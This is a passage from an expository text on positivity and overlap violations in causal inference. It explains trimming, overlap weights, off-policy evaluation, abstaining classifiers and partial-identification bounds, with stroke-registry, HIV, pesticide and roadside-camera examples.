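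Researchers can start by looking for propensity scores near 0 or 1. Most studies also record the covariates of untreated patients, which play the role of unlabelled deployment inputs, so a group that never receives the treatment is often visible in the data. The scores do not show how much bias the gap causes, however. Petersen and colleagues recommend a simulation check for this, which an earlier paper by Wang and others had proposed. Porter describes the steps:

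1. Fit a model of the treatment choice and a model of the outcome to the real data.
2. Generate many artificial data sets of the same size from the two models. The treatment effect in these data is known, because it follows from the fitted outcome model.
3. Apply the estimator to each artificial data set. The average gap between its estimates and the known effect is the estimated bias.

Porter treats the result as a warning if the estimated bias is about as large as the standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. The check is deliberately optimistic. The artificial data come from models that suit the estimator, so most of the remaining bias comes from poor overlap.

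In the simulation with chances from 0.001 to almost 1, the check found 78% of the true bias of inverse probability weighting, and it would have raised a warning in all ten samples that Porter examined. It found only 35% of the bias in samples of 200 in which one covariate nearly determined the treatment. For an estimator that uses only the outcome model, it found 9% of the bias when an automatic procedure chose the covariates. The procedure had dropped the covariate that caused the problem, so the artificial data had better overlap than the real data. Forcing the model to include the propensity score raised the figure to 55%.

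The check is more limited when the violation is structural. In the stroke registry, the artificial outcomes of treated late arrivals would come from a model fitted to data with no such patients. The check could show that weighting misses the outcomes the model predicts for them, but not whether those predictions are right.

Porter applied the check to 401 occasions on which HIV patients started a new drug combination containing lopinavir. All the patients had already taken protease inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lopinavir. The question was whether mutations in the virus make lopinavir less effective, so having a mutation plays the role of the treatment. The analysis adjusted for 35 covariates. One mutation, p82AFST, was present in 25% of cases, and another, p82MLC, in 1%, or about four cases.

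The outcome was the change in viral load on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means ten times as much virus. Porter used inverse probability weighting and targeted maximum likelihood, a method that combines weights with a fitted outcome model.

| Mutation | Method | Estimated effect | Reported standard error | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p82AFST (25%) | Inverse probability weighting | 0.66 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
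| p82AFST (25%) | Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| p82MLC (1%) | Inverse probability weighting | 1.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| p82MLC (1%) | Targeted maximum likelihood | 2.85 | 0.14 | −0.37 |

The two methods give similar estimates for the common mutation, which doctors already knew caused resistance. For the rare one, both give a large effect with a small standard error, but one estimate implies about 20 times as much virus and the other about 700 times. The estimated bias was larger than the standard error for targeted maximum likelihood and about equal to it for weighting. Neither bias was large enough to overturn the finding on its own.

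Porter therefore recomputed the standard errors by resampling the 401 cases with replacement and repeating the analysis on each sample. For the rare mutation, the standard error rose from 0.14 to 1.17 for weighting and to 2.77 for targeted maximum likelihood. The 95% confidence interval for weighting widened from about (1.0, 1.6) to about (−1.0, 3.6). Porter concluded that the data gave essentially no information about whether the rare mutation had an effect, or in which direction. The recomputed standard errors prevented a false conclusion here, but Porter's simulations show that even accurate standard errors can miss the bias from poor overlap.

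Many researchers do not report such checks. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies. Of these, 54 did not mention positivity and 20 reported a check for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning, which can learn treatment rules from past records, were less likely to state their causal assumptions than studies that used standard epidemiological methods.

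### When the past decision rule is known

Doctors do not record their probability of choosing a treatment, so researchers have to estimate propensity scores, but software such as the recommender system described earlier can log the exact probability of each choice. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new rule's performance from such records. The rule that made the past choices is the logging policy, and the new rule is the evaluation policy.

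Let π_b(x, a) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in a case with covariates x, and π_e(x, a) the same probability for the evaluation policy. The weight on each record is π_e(x, a) / π_b(x, a), as it was for the recommender logs. If the evaluation policy always gives the drug, the weight is 1/e(x) for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, the same as in inverse probability weighting.

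The overlap condition requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking any action the evaluation policy might take, so π_b(x, a) must be above zero whenever π_e(x, a) is. The introduction to *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) states this the wrong way round, although the paper's formal definitions are correct. The direction matters because actions that only the logging policy took get a weight of zero and do no harm.

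Positivity applies to combinations of cases and actions. The stroke doctors gave the drug to 500 patients, so the drug is well represented in the data, but the combination of drug and late arrival is not.

An analyst who knows the logging policy can tell exactly where the covered region ends. Unlike the average weight, the logged probabilities also distinguish structural violations, where the probability is exactly zero, from practical ones, where it is positive but very small, such as 0.0001.

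### Changing the question

A researcher who finds a positivity violation can change the estimand, the quantity the study sets out to estimate, because some estimands require less overlap than others. The registry cannot give the drug's effect on all stroke patients, but it does give the average effect on those who received it. Estimating that effect only requires that similar patients sometimes went without the drug. It is 17 percentage points, because 80% of the treated patients gained 20 points and 20% gained 5.

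The researcher can also study a different intervention, such as giving the drug to everyone who arrives within 24 hours and nobody else. This rule would raise recovery across the registry by 12 points compared with no treatment. Porter calls such rules realistic and defines them by a minimum propensity score that the analyst sets. A minimum of 0.05 gives the 24-hour rule. A minimum of 0.3 would limit the drug to early arrivals and reduce the effect to 10 points. A third option is trimming, which removes the late arrivals from the study population.

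When a violation is structural, the new question is often the better one. Doctors who would never give the drug after 24 hours have little use for an average that includes patients who arrive later. When the gap is due to chance, the researcher may be giving up the question that matters. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, describe this as moving the goalposts. They study policies such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%, which can produce combinations of exposures that nobody in the data had. They keep the original policy and report a range for its effect. Porter accepts changing the question but wants the choice made by a rule fixed in advance. Analysts would list questions from the original to the most modest, run the simulation check on each, and answer the one closest to the original whose estimated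 bias is acceptable.

Dropping a covariate is riskier. If the researcher ignores arrival time, every patient in the registry has a propensity score of 0.5 and positivity holds. The estimated effect is the raw difference of 27 points, well outside the possible range of 9 to 19. As Koo and colleagues note, adding a covariate may make unconfoundedness more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy.

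Deployment differs here because the operator of a deployed model usually cannot choose which cases to leave out. A researcher can exclude late arrivals from a study without affecting their care. The roadside classifier will receive night images, which are 40% of its inputs, whether or not anyone has estimated its accuracy on them. Its operator could switch it off after dark, but would then need another way to detect pedestrians at night.

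## Making claims only where there are data

The stroke registry supports a firm conclusion about patients who arrive within 24 hours but no conclusion about those who arrive later. A researcher can publish that conclusion, state which patients it covers, and make no claims about others.

There is a strong case for reporting a figure only for the 900 covered patients. A figure for all 1,000 has to include a guess about late arrivals that nothing in the registry could show to be wrong, and readers cannot separate that guess from the evidence. The narrower figure needs no such guess, and readers with an opinion about the other 100 patients can still add it. According to *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021), researchers usually value a reliable estimate for part of a population above an extrapolated or very noisy one for all of it. Randomized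 trials involve a similar trade-off when their volunteers don't represent the wider population.

### Dropping patients with extreme scores

Trimming means dropping patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, chose the cutoff by finding the group whose average effect can be estimated most precisely.

Suppose N patients share the propensity score e, and individual outcomes have the same variance σ² with and without treatment. Then Ne patients receive the treatment and N(1 − e) do not. The variance of the difference between their average outcomes is

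σ²/(Ne) + σ²/(N(1 − e)) = (σ²/N) · 1/(e(1 − e))

A patient with score e contributes to the variance of the estimated average effect in proportion to 1/(e(1 − e)), which is 4 at a score of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99. For n patients with mixed scores, the variance is σ² times the sum of the patients' values of 1/(e(1 − e)), divided by n².

Adding a patient to the group increases both the sum and n. A little algebra shows that the variance falls if the new patient's cost is less than about twice the group's average cost, and rises otherwise. The most precise group therefore contains everyone whose cost is at most twice the group's own average. Scores of e and 1 − e have the same cost, so the group is a band of scores from α to 1 − α, where

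1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × (average of 1/(e(1 − e)) inside the band)

The solution depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are evenly spread between 0 and 1, α is almost exactly 0.1, where the contribution to the variance is 11.1 at the edge of the band and averages 5.5 inside it. Crump and colleagues compared cutoffs for 36 distributions of scores. With a cutoff of 0.1, the variance was never more than 4% above the minimum, while a cutoff of 0.01 could leave it 71% above. The published article, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), therefore recommends a rule of thumb of discarding everyone with an estimated score outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so researchers cannot use it to pick the group with the most flattering result.

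In the registry, the variance factor is 6.25 for early arrivals and 5.33 for the middle group, so both stay in the analysis. It is infinite for late arrivals, so they are excluded. The average effect among the remaining 900 patients is 13.3 percentage points.

Trimming can remove far more of a real data set. Crump and colleagues used a well-known one with 185 participants in a job training programme and 2,490 people from a national household survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned $1,530 on average and the survey members $19,060. The 0.1 cut reduced the standard error of the estimated effect on yearly earnings from about $638,000 to $1,260, but it kept only 226 of the 2,675 people. The more precise estimate therefore applies only to 98 trainees and the 128 survey members who most resembled them. The estimate also changed with the cutoff, from a gain of $4,970 at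 0.01 to a loss of $740 at 0.1. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) concludes that in samples like this one, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator.

### Overlap weights

A cutoff of 0.1 counts a patient with a score of 0.101 in full and ignores one with a score of 0.099. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) shows how much the choice of cutoff can change an estimate. It compares the medical spending of white and Hispanic Americans with similar characteristics, treating ethnicity as the "treatment". The estimated gap was $699 with everyone included, $611 with a cutoff of 0.01, $1,326 with 0.05 and $1,171 with 0.1.

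They propose weights that fade out gradually. A treated patient with score e gets the weight 1 − e, and an untreated patient with the same score gets e. Patients with score e therefore count in proportion to e(1 − e), which is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. This is the inverse of the term 1/(e(1 − e)) in the trimming rule, so patients count more where the data can measure the treatment effect more precisely. If outcomes have the same variance throughout, no other weighting of the patients gives a more precise estimate.

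In the registry, the 400 treated early arrivals get a weight of 0.2 each and the 100 untreated ones get 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 80. The two middle groups have a total weight of 75 each. Late arrivals get a weight of zero. The weighted effect is (80 × 20 + 75 × 5) / 155 = 12.7 points.

Li and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the heart to measure its function. Estimated 30-day survival was 5.9 percentage points lower with the catheter using inverse probability weighting (standard error 2.5) and 6.5 points lower using overlap weights (standard error 1.3).

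Researchers disagree about whether the group behind such an estimate is of interest in itself. Crump and colleagues, who derived the same weights, say it would be hard to argue that it is, and treat the group as a convenient summary with good statistical properties. Li and colleagues argue that it often is, because patients with scores near 0.5 are those whom doctors might or might not treat, so research could most easily change decisions about them. This argument is convincing if scores near 0.5 reflect real disagreement among doctors about similar patients, but weaker if they reflect something else, such as which hospital had the equipment.

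### Shifting the odds of treatment

Trimming and overlap weights change the population. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, keeps the population and changes the intervention. Instead of asking what would happen if everyone received the treatment, he asks what would happen if everyone's odds of receiving it were δ times as high. A patient with score e would then have the score

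δe / (δe + 1 − e)

With δ = 1.5, a 25% chance becomes 33%, a 50% chance becomes 60%, and a 1% chance becomes about 1.5%. A chance of zero stays at zero, so the method needs no positivity assumption. It also avoids extreme weights, because for δ above 1, no patient in a study of a single decision gets a weight above δ.

If doctors in the registry doubled the odds of giving the drug (δ = 2), the chance of getting it would rise from 80% to 89% for early arrivals and from 25% to 40% for the middle group. The overall recovery rate would rise from 50.5% to 51.7%. As δ grows, this rate approaches the 54% expected if everyone who arrives within 24 hours were treated, and as δ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the 42% expected if nobody were.

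The approach is most useful when doctors make repeated treatment decisions. With ten decisions there are 1,024 possible treatment histories, and Kennedy calculates that even a randomized trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of observing them all. His method summarizes the results in one curve over δ, however many decisions there are. Kennedy acknowledges that the curve is more descriptive than prescriptive. It shows what would happen if doctors prescribed the drug somewhat more freely, but not which patients should get it.

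The registry thus supports several correct answers:

| Quantity | Result | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the treated | 17 points | The 500 patients who received the drug |
| Trimmed effect | 13.3 points | The 900 who arrived within 24 hours, counted equally |
| Overlap-weighted effect | 12.7 points | The same 900, with the least predictable treatment decisions counting most |
| Doubled odds of treatment | 1.2 points | All 1,000, with late arrivals still untreated |
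| Drug for everyone against drug for nobody | 9 to 19 points | All 1,000 |

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier can similarly limit its predictions by abstaining on some inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) proved a guarantee for such a classifier that holds for any deployment inputs, including those an adversary chooses.

Their learner has n labelled training examples, n unlabelled deployment inputs and a fixed class of classifiers. It assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

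1. Find a classifier h in the class that gets every training label right.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training inputs, but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and repeat step 2. If there is none, stop.

The true rule agrees with h on all the training inputs, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the search stops, at most a fraction ε of the deployment inputs are therefore both accepted and mislabelled by h. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No training input lies in any rejected region, so new inputs from the training distribution will rarely fall there either. With the best choice of ε, the error and rejection rates are both at most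 about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its complexity.

The error rate is the share of *all* deployment inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. If the limit is 1% and the classifier accepts only 2% of the inputs, half of its answers could be wrong. The limit on rejections applies only to inputs from the training distribution, so a classifier that rejects every deployment input can still satisfy the guarantee. This is why the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which apply to algorithms that must label every input.

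In the example of the four coloured squares, the striped and checkerboard rules agree on the left squares and disagree on the right ones. If the class contains both rules, the algorithm rejects the right squares, which are half of all deployment inputs, and makes no errors on the rest. If the class contains only horizontal boundaries, nothing in it contradicts h, so the algorithm accepts all four squares. It then makes errors if the true rule is the checkerboard, which is outside the class. Abstention still requires an assumption about uncovered inputs, because the choice of class determines which inputs the algorithm rejects.

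Searching a whole class for a rival classifier can also take too much computing time to be practical. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, sought fast algorithms by letting the learner accept or reject the deployment sample as a whole. The learner tests the training and deployment inputs, and may decline to return a classifier if the sample fails. If the sample passes, the learner must return a classifier with low deployment error. The test must pass samples whose inputs follow the training distribution, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

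Fast algorithms exist for several simple classes when the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. One such class is halfspaces, which split the inputs with one flat boundary. The labelled examples determine this boundary up to a slight tilt, so only inputs in the thin wedge between the learned boundary and its slightly tilted versions are in doubt. The learner therefore checks that few deployment inputs can lie there.

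Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from yes-or-no labels to numerical predictions in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. They require training inputs with few extreme values and place no condition on the deployment inputs. Their fastest algorithm covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than the networks in common use. The approach also judges the sample as a whole, so a learner that refuses the roadside camera's images because of the night ones also refuses the day and dusk images, unless the operator separates them beforehand.

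### Learning only from actions in the log

Software that learns decision rules from logs has a further reason for caution, because it actively searches for the rule with the highest estimated reward. Sachdeva and colleagues, whose analysis of recommender logs appeared earlier, consider three remedies for products that the old rule never showed:

- Restrict the actions: the new rule may choose only products that the old rule could have shown to the same user. The operator then has to work out the old rule's choices for every new user.
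- Extrapolate the rewards: a model predicts how users would have responded to the missing products.
- Restrict the rules: the learner considers only rules that rarely choose never-shown products. It can use the average weight to check this.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a rule chooses products that were never shown 5% of the time, the estimate for that rule is too low by at most 0.05. Restricting the rules therefore leaves a small error with a known maximum, while restricting the actions removes the error but gives up any gain from the missing products.

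The danger is greater when decisions are made in sequence. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) studied this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action available next. If that next action is absent from the data, the agent's neural network extrapolates its value. Picking the highest of many such estimates favours those that are too high, and the error spreads to the earlier actions that lead there. An agent that can act will try the overvalued action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed log never gets this correction.

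Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated one-legged robot from three kinds of log: the full history of another agent's training, the experience of a second agent while both were learning, and the actions of an expert. In all three cases, the agents that learned from logs did worse than the agents that had produced them. The second case gives the clearest evidence, since both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions. With the expert's log, which contains almost no mistakes to learn from, the value estimates diverged. To fix this, they trained a second model to propose actions similar to those in the log and let the agent choose only among slightly adjusted versions of these proposals. This agent matched or beat the ones that had produced the data.

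### Moving the goalposts

Koo and colleagues' objection to changing the question is old, and Crump and colleagues used it as their title. In *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) adapt a song lyric to describe researchers who change the question: "When I'm not near the parameter I love, I love the parameter I'm near." Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that the result may not represent the people a policy will affect.

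The new population can also be hard to recognize. "People with a score between 0.1 and 0.9 in a model with 72 covariates" is a much less clear description than "patients who arrive within 24 hours." *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) warns that the people a fitted model places at the extremes may differ greatly from those a researcher would expect. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, point out that describing the overlap population is an active research topic. With many covariates, small differences between the groups add up, and *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) concludes that researchers may then have to trim a large share of the sample.

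The worst mistake is to trim the data but keep the original claim. Ma and colleagues simulated this with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the treatment choice with a model of the outcome and normally needs only one of them to be right. They made the treatment model right and the outcome model wrong. When they discarded comparison units with scores above 0.9 but still reported the effect for the whole treated group, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 34% of the time, compared with 94% without trimming. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) treats trimming as a source of bias in the original estimate and tries to measure how large that bias could be.

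Crump and colleagues agree that a trimmed estimate should not replace the original, and they recommend reporting both so that readers can see an imprecise estimate for everyone beside a precise one for some. They also say that the trimmed estimate is enough by itself when a regulator wants to know whether a drug harms *any* identifiable group, because that requires a precise estimate for one group and not an average over all of them. More generally, the changed estimand is useful if the decision concerns only the covered cases and the person making it can tell which cases those are. A hospital that follows the 24-hour rule meets both conditions. A government deciding whether to fund a treatment for everyone does not meet the first, and a doctor who sees only a score from a complicated model may not meet the second.

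### What happens to the refused inputs

If the roadside classifier declines to judge night images, some fallback takes over, even if that means doing nothing. The error rate of the whole system is then

0.075 + 0.4 × (error rate of the fallback at night)

The fallback's error rate at night may be known, unlike the classifier's. If human staff judge the night images and are known to get 10% of them wrong, the system's error rate is 0.115. Refusal can thus replace a risk that the archive does not determine with one that the operator can calculate, though the operator must pay the night staff. Refusal improves on the classifier only if the fallback makes fewer errors at night than the classifier would have, and the operator cannot tell from the archive whether it does.

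A weak fallback harms the same people every time, because the model refuses the cases least like its training data. At the hospital that trained its model on adults only, every refused patient could be a child. Refusal also preserves the gap in the data. A recommender that shows only products from its old log produces a new log that lacks the same products, and a hospital that never treats late arrivals gathers no evidence about treating them.

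## Reporting a range: bounds on the uncovered part

A government deciding whether to fund thrombolysis for every stroke patient needs the average effect on all 1,000 patients in the registry, including late arrivals. That effect is not identified, but it must lie between 9 and 19 percentage points, and an analyst can report that range. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value.

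Reporting a range answers the question people asked, and every value in the range is compatible with the data, so readers cannot mistake a guess about late arrivals for evidence. A range also shows how much the missing group could matter, which a narrower claim leaves out. Late arrivals can change the average effect by at most 10 points, while night images can change the roadside classifier's error rate by 40. Many decisions do not need a single number. If the drug is worth funding whenever it raises recovery by at least 8 points, the range is enough for the government to decide.

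### Bounds that need only a limited outcome

Let ℓ and u be the lowest and highest values an outcome can take, such as 0 and 1 for an error. The average over the uncovered region has to lie between them. If α is the covered share, the overall average is therefore at least

α · (average over covered inputs) + (1 − α) · ℓ

and at most the same expression with u in place of ℓ. The width of the range is (1 − α)(u − ℓ), the uncovered share times the range of the outcome. For the camera this is 0.4 × 1, which gives the range from 0.075 to 0.475. A larger archive locates the two ends more precisely but doesn't bring them closer together.

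Susmann and colleagues trace such bounds to Charles Manski (1990) and James Robins (1989), who independently derived them for a harder problem, without assuming overlap or unconfoundedness. Every patient then has one unknown outcome. In the registry, 320 of the 500 treated patients recovered. If the 500 untreated patients had received the drug, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the recovery rate with the drug lies between 32% and 82%. By the same reasoning, the rate without it lies between 18.5% and 68.5%, and the effect between −36.5 and 63.5 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, because each patient's unknown outcome could be the same as the observed one. With unconfoundedness, the outcomes of treated patients can be used to estimate those of untreated patients who arrived equally early. Only the late arrivals'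 missing outcomes remain unknown, and the width falls to 10 points.

The whole range from 9 to 19 is above zero, so giving the drug to everyone is better than giving it to nobody, whatever it does for late arrivals. But the 24-hour rule gives a recovery rate of 54%, and treating everyone gives between 51% and 61%. Extending the drug to late arrivals could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 3 points or raise it by as much as 7, and we can't tell which from the registry.

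### Rare cases that stay in the population

In real studies, propensity scores of 0.001 cause as much trouble as scores of exactly 0. Susmann and colleagues handle both in the same way. The analyst picks a threshold c. For patients with a score of c or less, the analyst ignores the few treated outcomes and lets the recovery rate with the drug be anything from 0 to 1. Patients with a score of 1 − c or more get the same allowance for their recovery rate without the drug. If unconfoundedness holds, the average effect lies in a range whose width is

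(share of patients with a score of at most c) + (share with a score of at least 1 − c)

Unlike trimming, this method keeps these patients in the population, which widens the range. A higher threshold widens the range but makes the estimate for the remaining patients more precise, since none of them has a huge weight. The analyst computes the range for many thresholds and reports the narrowest. Choosing the narrowest range would normally make a confidence interval too optimistic, so Susmann and colleagues adjust for it. With 162 combinations of settings, the adjustment made the margins for sampling error about 10% wider.

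They tested the method on simulated studies with a true effect of 23 points, concentrating on samples where at least one patient had a weight above 100. With 500 patients, the usual 95% interval, from a doubly robust estimator, averaged 165 points wide out of a possible 200 and excluded zero in 15% of samples. The new interval averaged 22 points wide at the finest smoothing setting and excluded zero in 99%. These samples were the worst cases for the usual method. Across all samples of that size, the usual interval was typically narrower, with a median width of 17 points against 26 for the new one, but in a minority of samples it covered every possible value.

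In real data from the heart catheter study, the usual interval for the effect on 30-day survival across all 5,735 patients ran from −100 to +100 points, while the bounds, including sampling error, ran from −10 to −3. Both of Li and colleagues' weighted estimates, −5.9 and −6.5, fall within these bounds. The bounds are narrow because very few patients had extreme scores. Susmann and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can exclude zero only if the uncovered group is small relative to the effect among the other patients. An operator with 40% of inputs uncovered needs a stronger assumption.

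### Assuming that outcomes change gradually

In the worst case, the camera's classifier gets every night image wrong. Few engineers would expect this when its error rate is 5% by day and 20% at dusk. A Lipschitz assumption quantifies that expectation by limiting the change in the average outcome to at most a constant L per unit of distance between inputs.

Suppose an engineer places the image types on a scale of darkness, with day at 0, dusk at 2 and night at 3. Night is then at distance 1 from dusk. If L is 0.1, the night-time error rate is within 0.1 of the rate at dusk, so it lies between 10% and 30%. The total risk lies between 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.115 and 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.195. Larger values of L give wider ranges:

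| L | Night-time error rate | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 12.5% to 27.5% | 0.125 to 0.185 |
| 0.1 | 10% to 30% | 0.115 to 0.195 |
| 0.2 | 0% to 40% | 0.075 to 0.235 |
| 0.4 | 0% to 60% | 0.075 to 0.315 |
| 0.8 or more | 0% to 100% | 0.075 to 0.475 |

In the archive, the error rates by day and at dusk differ by 0.15 over a distance of 2, so L must be at least 0.075 per unit, and the table starts there. At L = 0.1, the plain weighted estimate of 7.5% is impossible because it implies no errors at night. The estimates of 12.5% and 17.5% are both possible.

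Other assumptions can narrow the range further. Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that the outcome only rises or only falls along some scale, such as a patient's risk score. If the classifier cannot do better at night than at dusk, the total risk is at least 0.155. Together with L = 0.1, this gives a range from 0.155 to 0.195.

### From three image types to thousands of records

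Khan and colleagues work out bounds for off-policy evaluation. They split the average reward of the new rule, the evaluation policy, into two terms. The first comes from combinations of case and action that the logging policy could produce, and weighting estimates it. The second comes from combinations that the logging policy could not produce, and it is not identified.

To find the lowest possible value of the second term, they assign each record i an unknown average reward tᵢ and look for the values that make the total as small as possible, under two conditions:

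- For a covered record, tᵢ equals the prediction of a model fitted to the covered data.
- For any two records, the values differ by at most L times the distance between them.

This is a linear program, the minimization of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The second condition applies to every pair of records, and 10,000 records form about 50 million pairs. In the worst case, the running time of the fastest general solvers grows with the fifth power of the number of records.

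Khan and colleagues prove that no solver is necessary. The smallest possible value for an uncovered record i is

tᵢ = the largest value of μ̂(xⱼ) − L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all covered records j

where μ̂ is the fitted model and d the distance. If the result is below the lowest possible reward, the analyst uses that reward instead. The upper limit follows in the same way, with a plus sign and the smallest value.

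The formula works because uncovered records never tighten each other's limits. If the camera is also used on foggy nights, at 4 on the darkness scale, and L is 0.1, then dusk is 2 units away with an error rate of 20%, so the error rate in fog could be as low as 20% − 20% = 0%. Going through ordinary nights gives the same limit, since their error rate could be as low as 10% and the rate in fog another 10 points lower. In general, the distance through an uncovered point is at least as long as the direct distance from a covered one, so it cannot give a tighter limit. The time needed to compute the formula grows only with the square of the number of records. The formula fails if the analyst assumes both gradual change and monotonicity, because uncovered records can then tighten each other's limits.

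These bounds are the tightest that the assumption allows, even with unlimited data, but estimating them can take many records. With d covariates and n records, the typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)) in the worst case. With five covariates, halving the error then takes 128 times as many records, compared with four times as many for bounds that assume only that the outcome has a limited range.

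### Two tests with known answers

For the first test, Khan and colleagues turned a yeast classification data set into a log. The data set has 1,299 records with eight measurements each. An action is a guess at which of four classes a record belongs to, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The logging policy was the same as the new policy, except that it never made guesses that the new policy gave a probability below 5%.

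The data could show that some values of L were too small. The fitted model was compatible with L = 1 in about 79% of samples of 1,000 records, but in no samples of 3,000 or more. With L between 3 and 5, the range contained the true value, give or take 0.01, in 97% to 98% of samples of 10,000. But setting L this high assumes little, since at L = 5, two records that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement put no limit on each other.

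To compare widths with an earlier method by Ben-Michael and others, they reduced each measurement to two values and set L to 1. The average width was about 0.003 with 1,000 records and 0.002 with 3,000, and the earlier method's ranges were 43% to 58% wider. This comparison shows little about how much assuming gradual change helps. If distance works as in the first part of the test, records with different measurements are at least 1 apart, so L = 1 restricts only records with identical measurements.

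The second test is more informative. In 2009, Yahoo's front page showed each visitor a news article picked at random and recorded any click. Khan and colleagues took one hour of these data and kept only the visits that a more selective rule could have produced. That rule showed only the more promising half of the articles to visitors who scored below a cutoff on one characteristic. They then estimated the click rate of rules with lower cutoffs, which let some of these visitors see any article. Because Yahoo had picked articles at random, they could check the results against estimates from randomly assigned data, where overlap holds for every rule.

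With a cutoff of 0.25 instead of 0.5, 16.8% of the visits violated overlap, and the range at L = 1 was 73.5% narrower than the worst-case range. With a cutoff of 0.4, 4.3% of the visits violated overlap, and the range was 91.5% narrower. A model that simply extrapolated overestimated click rates, and its error grew with the gap. The ranges also widened as the gap grew, and for the larger values of L they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the randomly chosen articles.

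### Pesticides and hypertension

Koo and colleagues used the same kind of assumption to study policies that reduce pesticide exposure. Their data cover 259 mothers in a study based in Salinas, California, and record each mother's exposure to seven classes of pesticide and whether she later had hypertension. Exposures to the first five classes had correlations of 0.70 to 0.88, so a mother with high exposure to one usually had high exposure to the other four.

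They compared reducing all seven exposures by the same percentage with reducing only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides. For each level of education, the covered region is the smallest convex shape that contains every observed combination of the seven exposures and the mother's age. Reducing all seven exposures by up to 20% kept at least 97% of the new combinations inside the region. Reducing only neonicotinoids put a quarter of the combinations outside it at a 5% reduction and nearly half at 20%.

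Koo and colleagues compare each outside combination with the nearest point inside the region. The range for its probability of hypertension is the probability at that nearest point, plus or minus L times the distance. The nearest points all lie on the region's boundary, where the data land with probability zero, so overlap fails again and no weights can represent an average over the boundary. Koo and colleagues therefore move each nearest point slightly inward, which makes the ranges a little wider but allows ordinary confidence intervals.

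They measured distance in standard deviations and focused on L = 0.15, which lets the probability of hypertension change by 15 percentage points per standard deviation. This was about the steepest slope of the fitted model inside the covered region. The results for neonicotinoids depended on the method:

- The standard method, which assumes positivity, found a protective association at every reduction up to 20%. Its 95% intervals all excluded zero, and larger reductions seemed more precisely beneficial even though more of the estimate came from mixtures that no mother had.
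- With L = 0.15, the intervals excluded zero only for reductions below 5%, where the effects were negligible.

The two methods gave nearly the same results for the policy that reduces all seven exposures. Both estimated effects of at most half a percentage point for reductions up to 11%, and both intervals included zero for reductions above about 12%.

The intervals in the pesticide study have no formal guarantee. The theory requires a covered region that is known in advance or drawn from separate data. Each education group had fewer than 100 mothers, so Koo and colleagues drew the region from the full sample. A version that satisfies the theory gave intervals 4 to 28 times as wide. Wider intervals would make the protective association even less certain, so this weakness does not undermine the main finding.

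### The assumption that nobody can check

Critics can object that this only replaces a guess about the outcome with a guess about L. The archive can show that L is too small, as in the yeast test, but not that it is large enough. The two worlds from the impossibility argument have identical archives, but L must be at least 0.2 in world A, where the classifier makes no errors at night, and at least 0.8 in world B, where it is always wrong at night. Khan and colleagues say that the outcome may change much faster in the uncovered region. For the same reason, Koo and colleagues call their value of L a benchmark, not an estimate.

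The reason for a gap can cast doubt on the bounds. If doctors stop giving thrombolysis after 24 hours because they expect it to do harm after that, recovery may change fastest where there are no data. A gap that arises by chance, such as having too few mothers with an unusual mixture of pesticides, gives no such reason for doubt.

The result also depends on how the analyst measures distance. If the engineer had put night at 4 on the darkness scale instead of 3, the smallest L that fits the archive would still be 0.075, but the same images would put the risk between 0.095 and 0.215 instead of between 0.125 and 0.185. Khan and colleagues therefore want analysts to choose covariates and a distance for which expert knowledge makes gradual change plausible. They warn that with very many covariates most points are far apart, so the bounds become loose. Categories are also difficult, because the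 average outcome may be very different between them.

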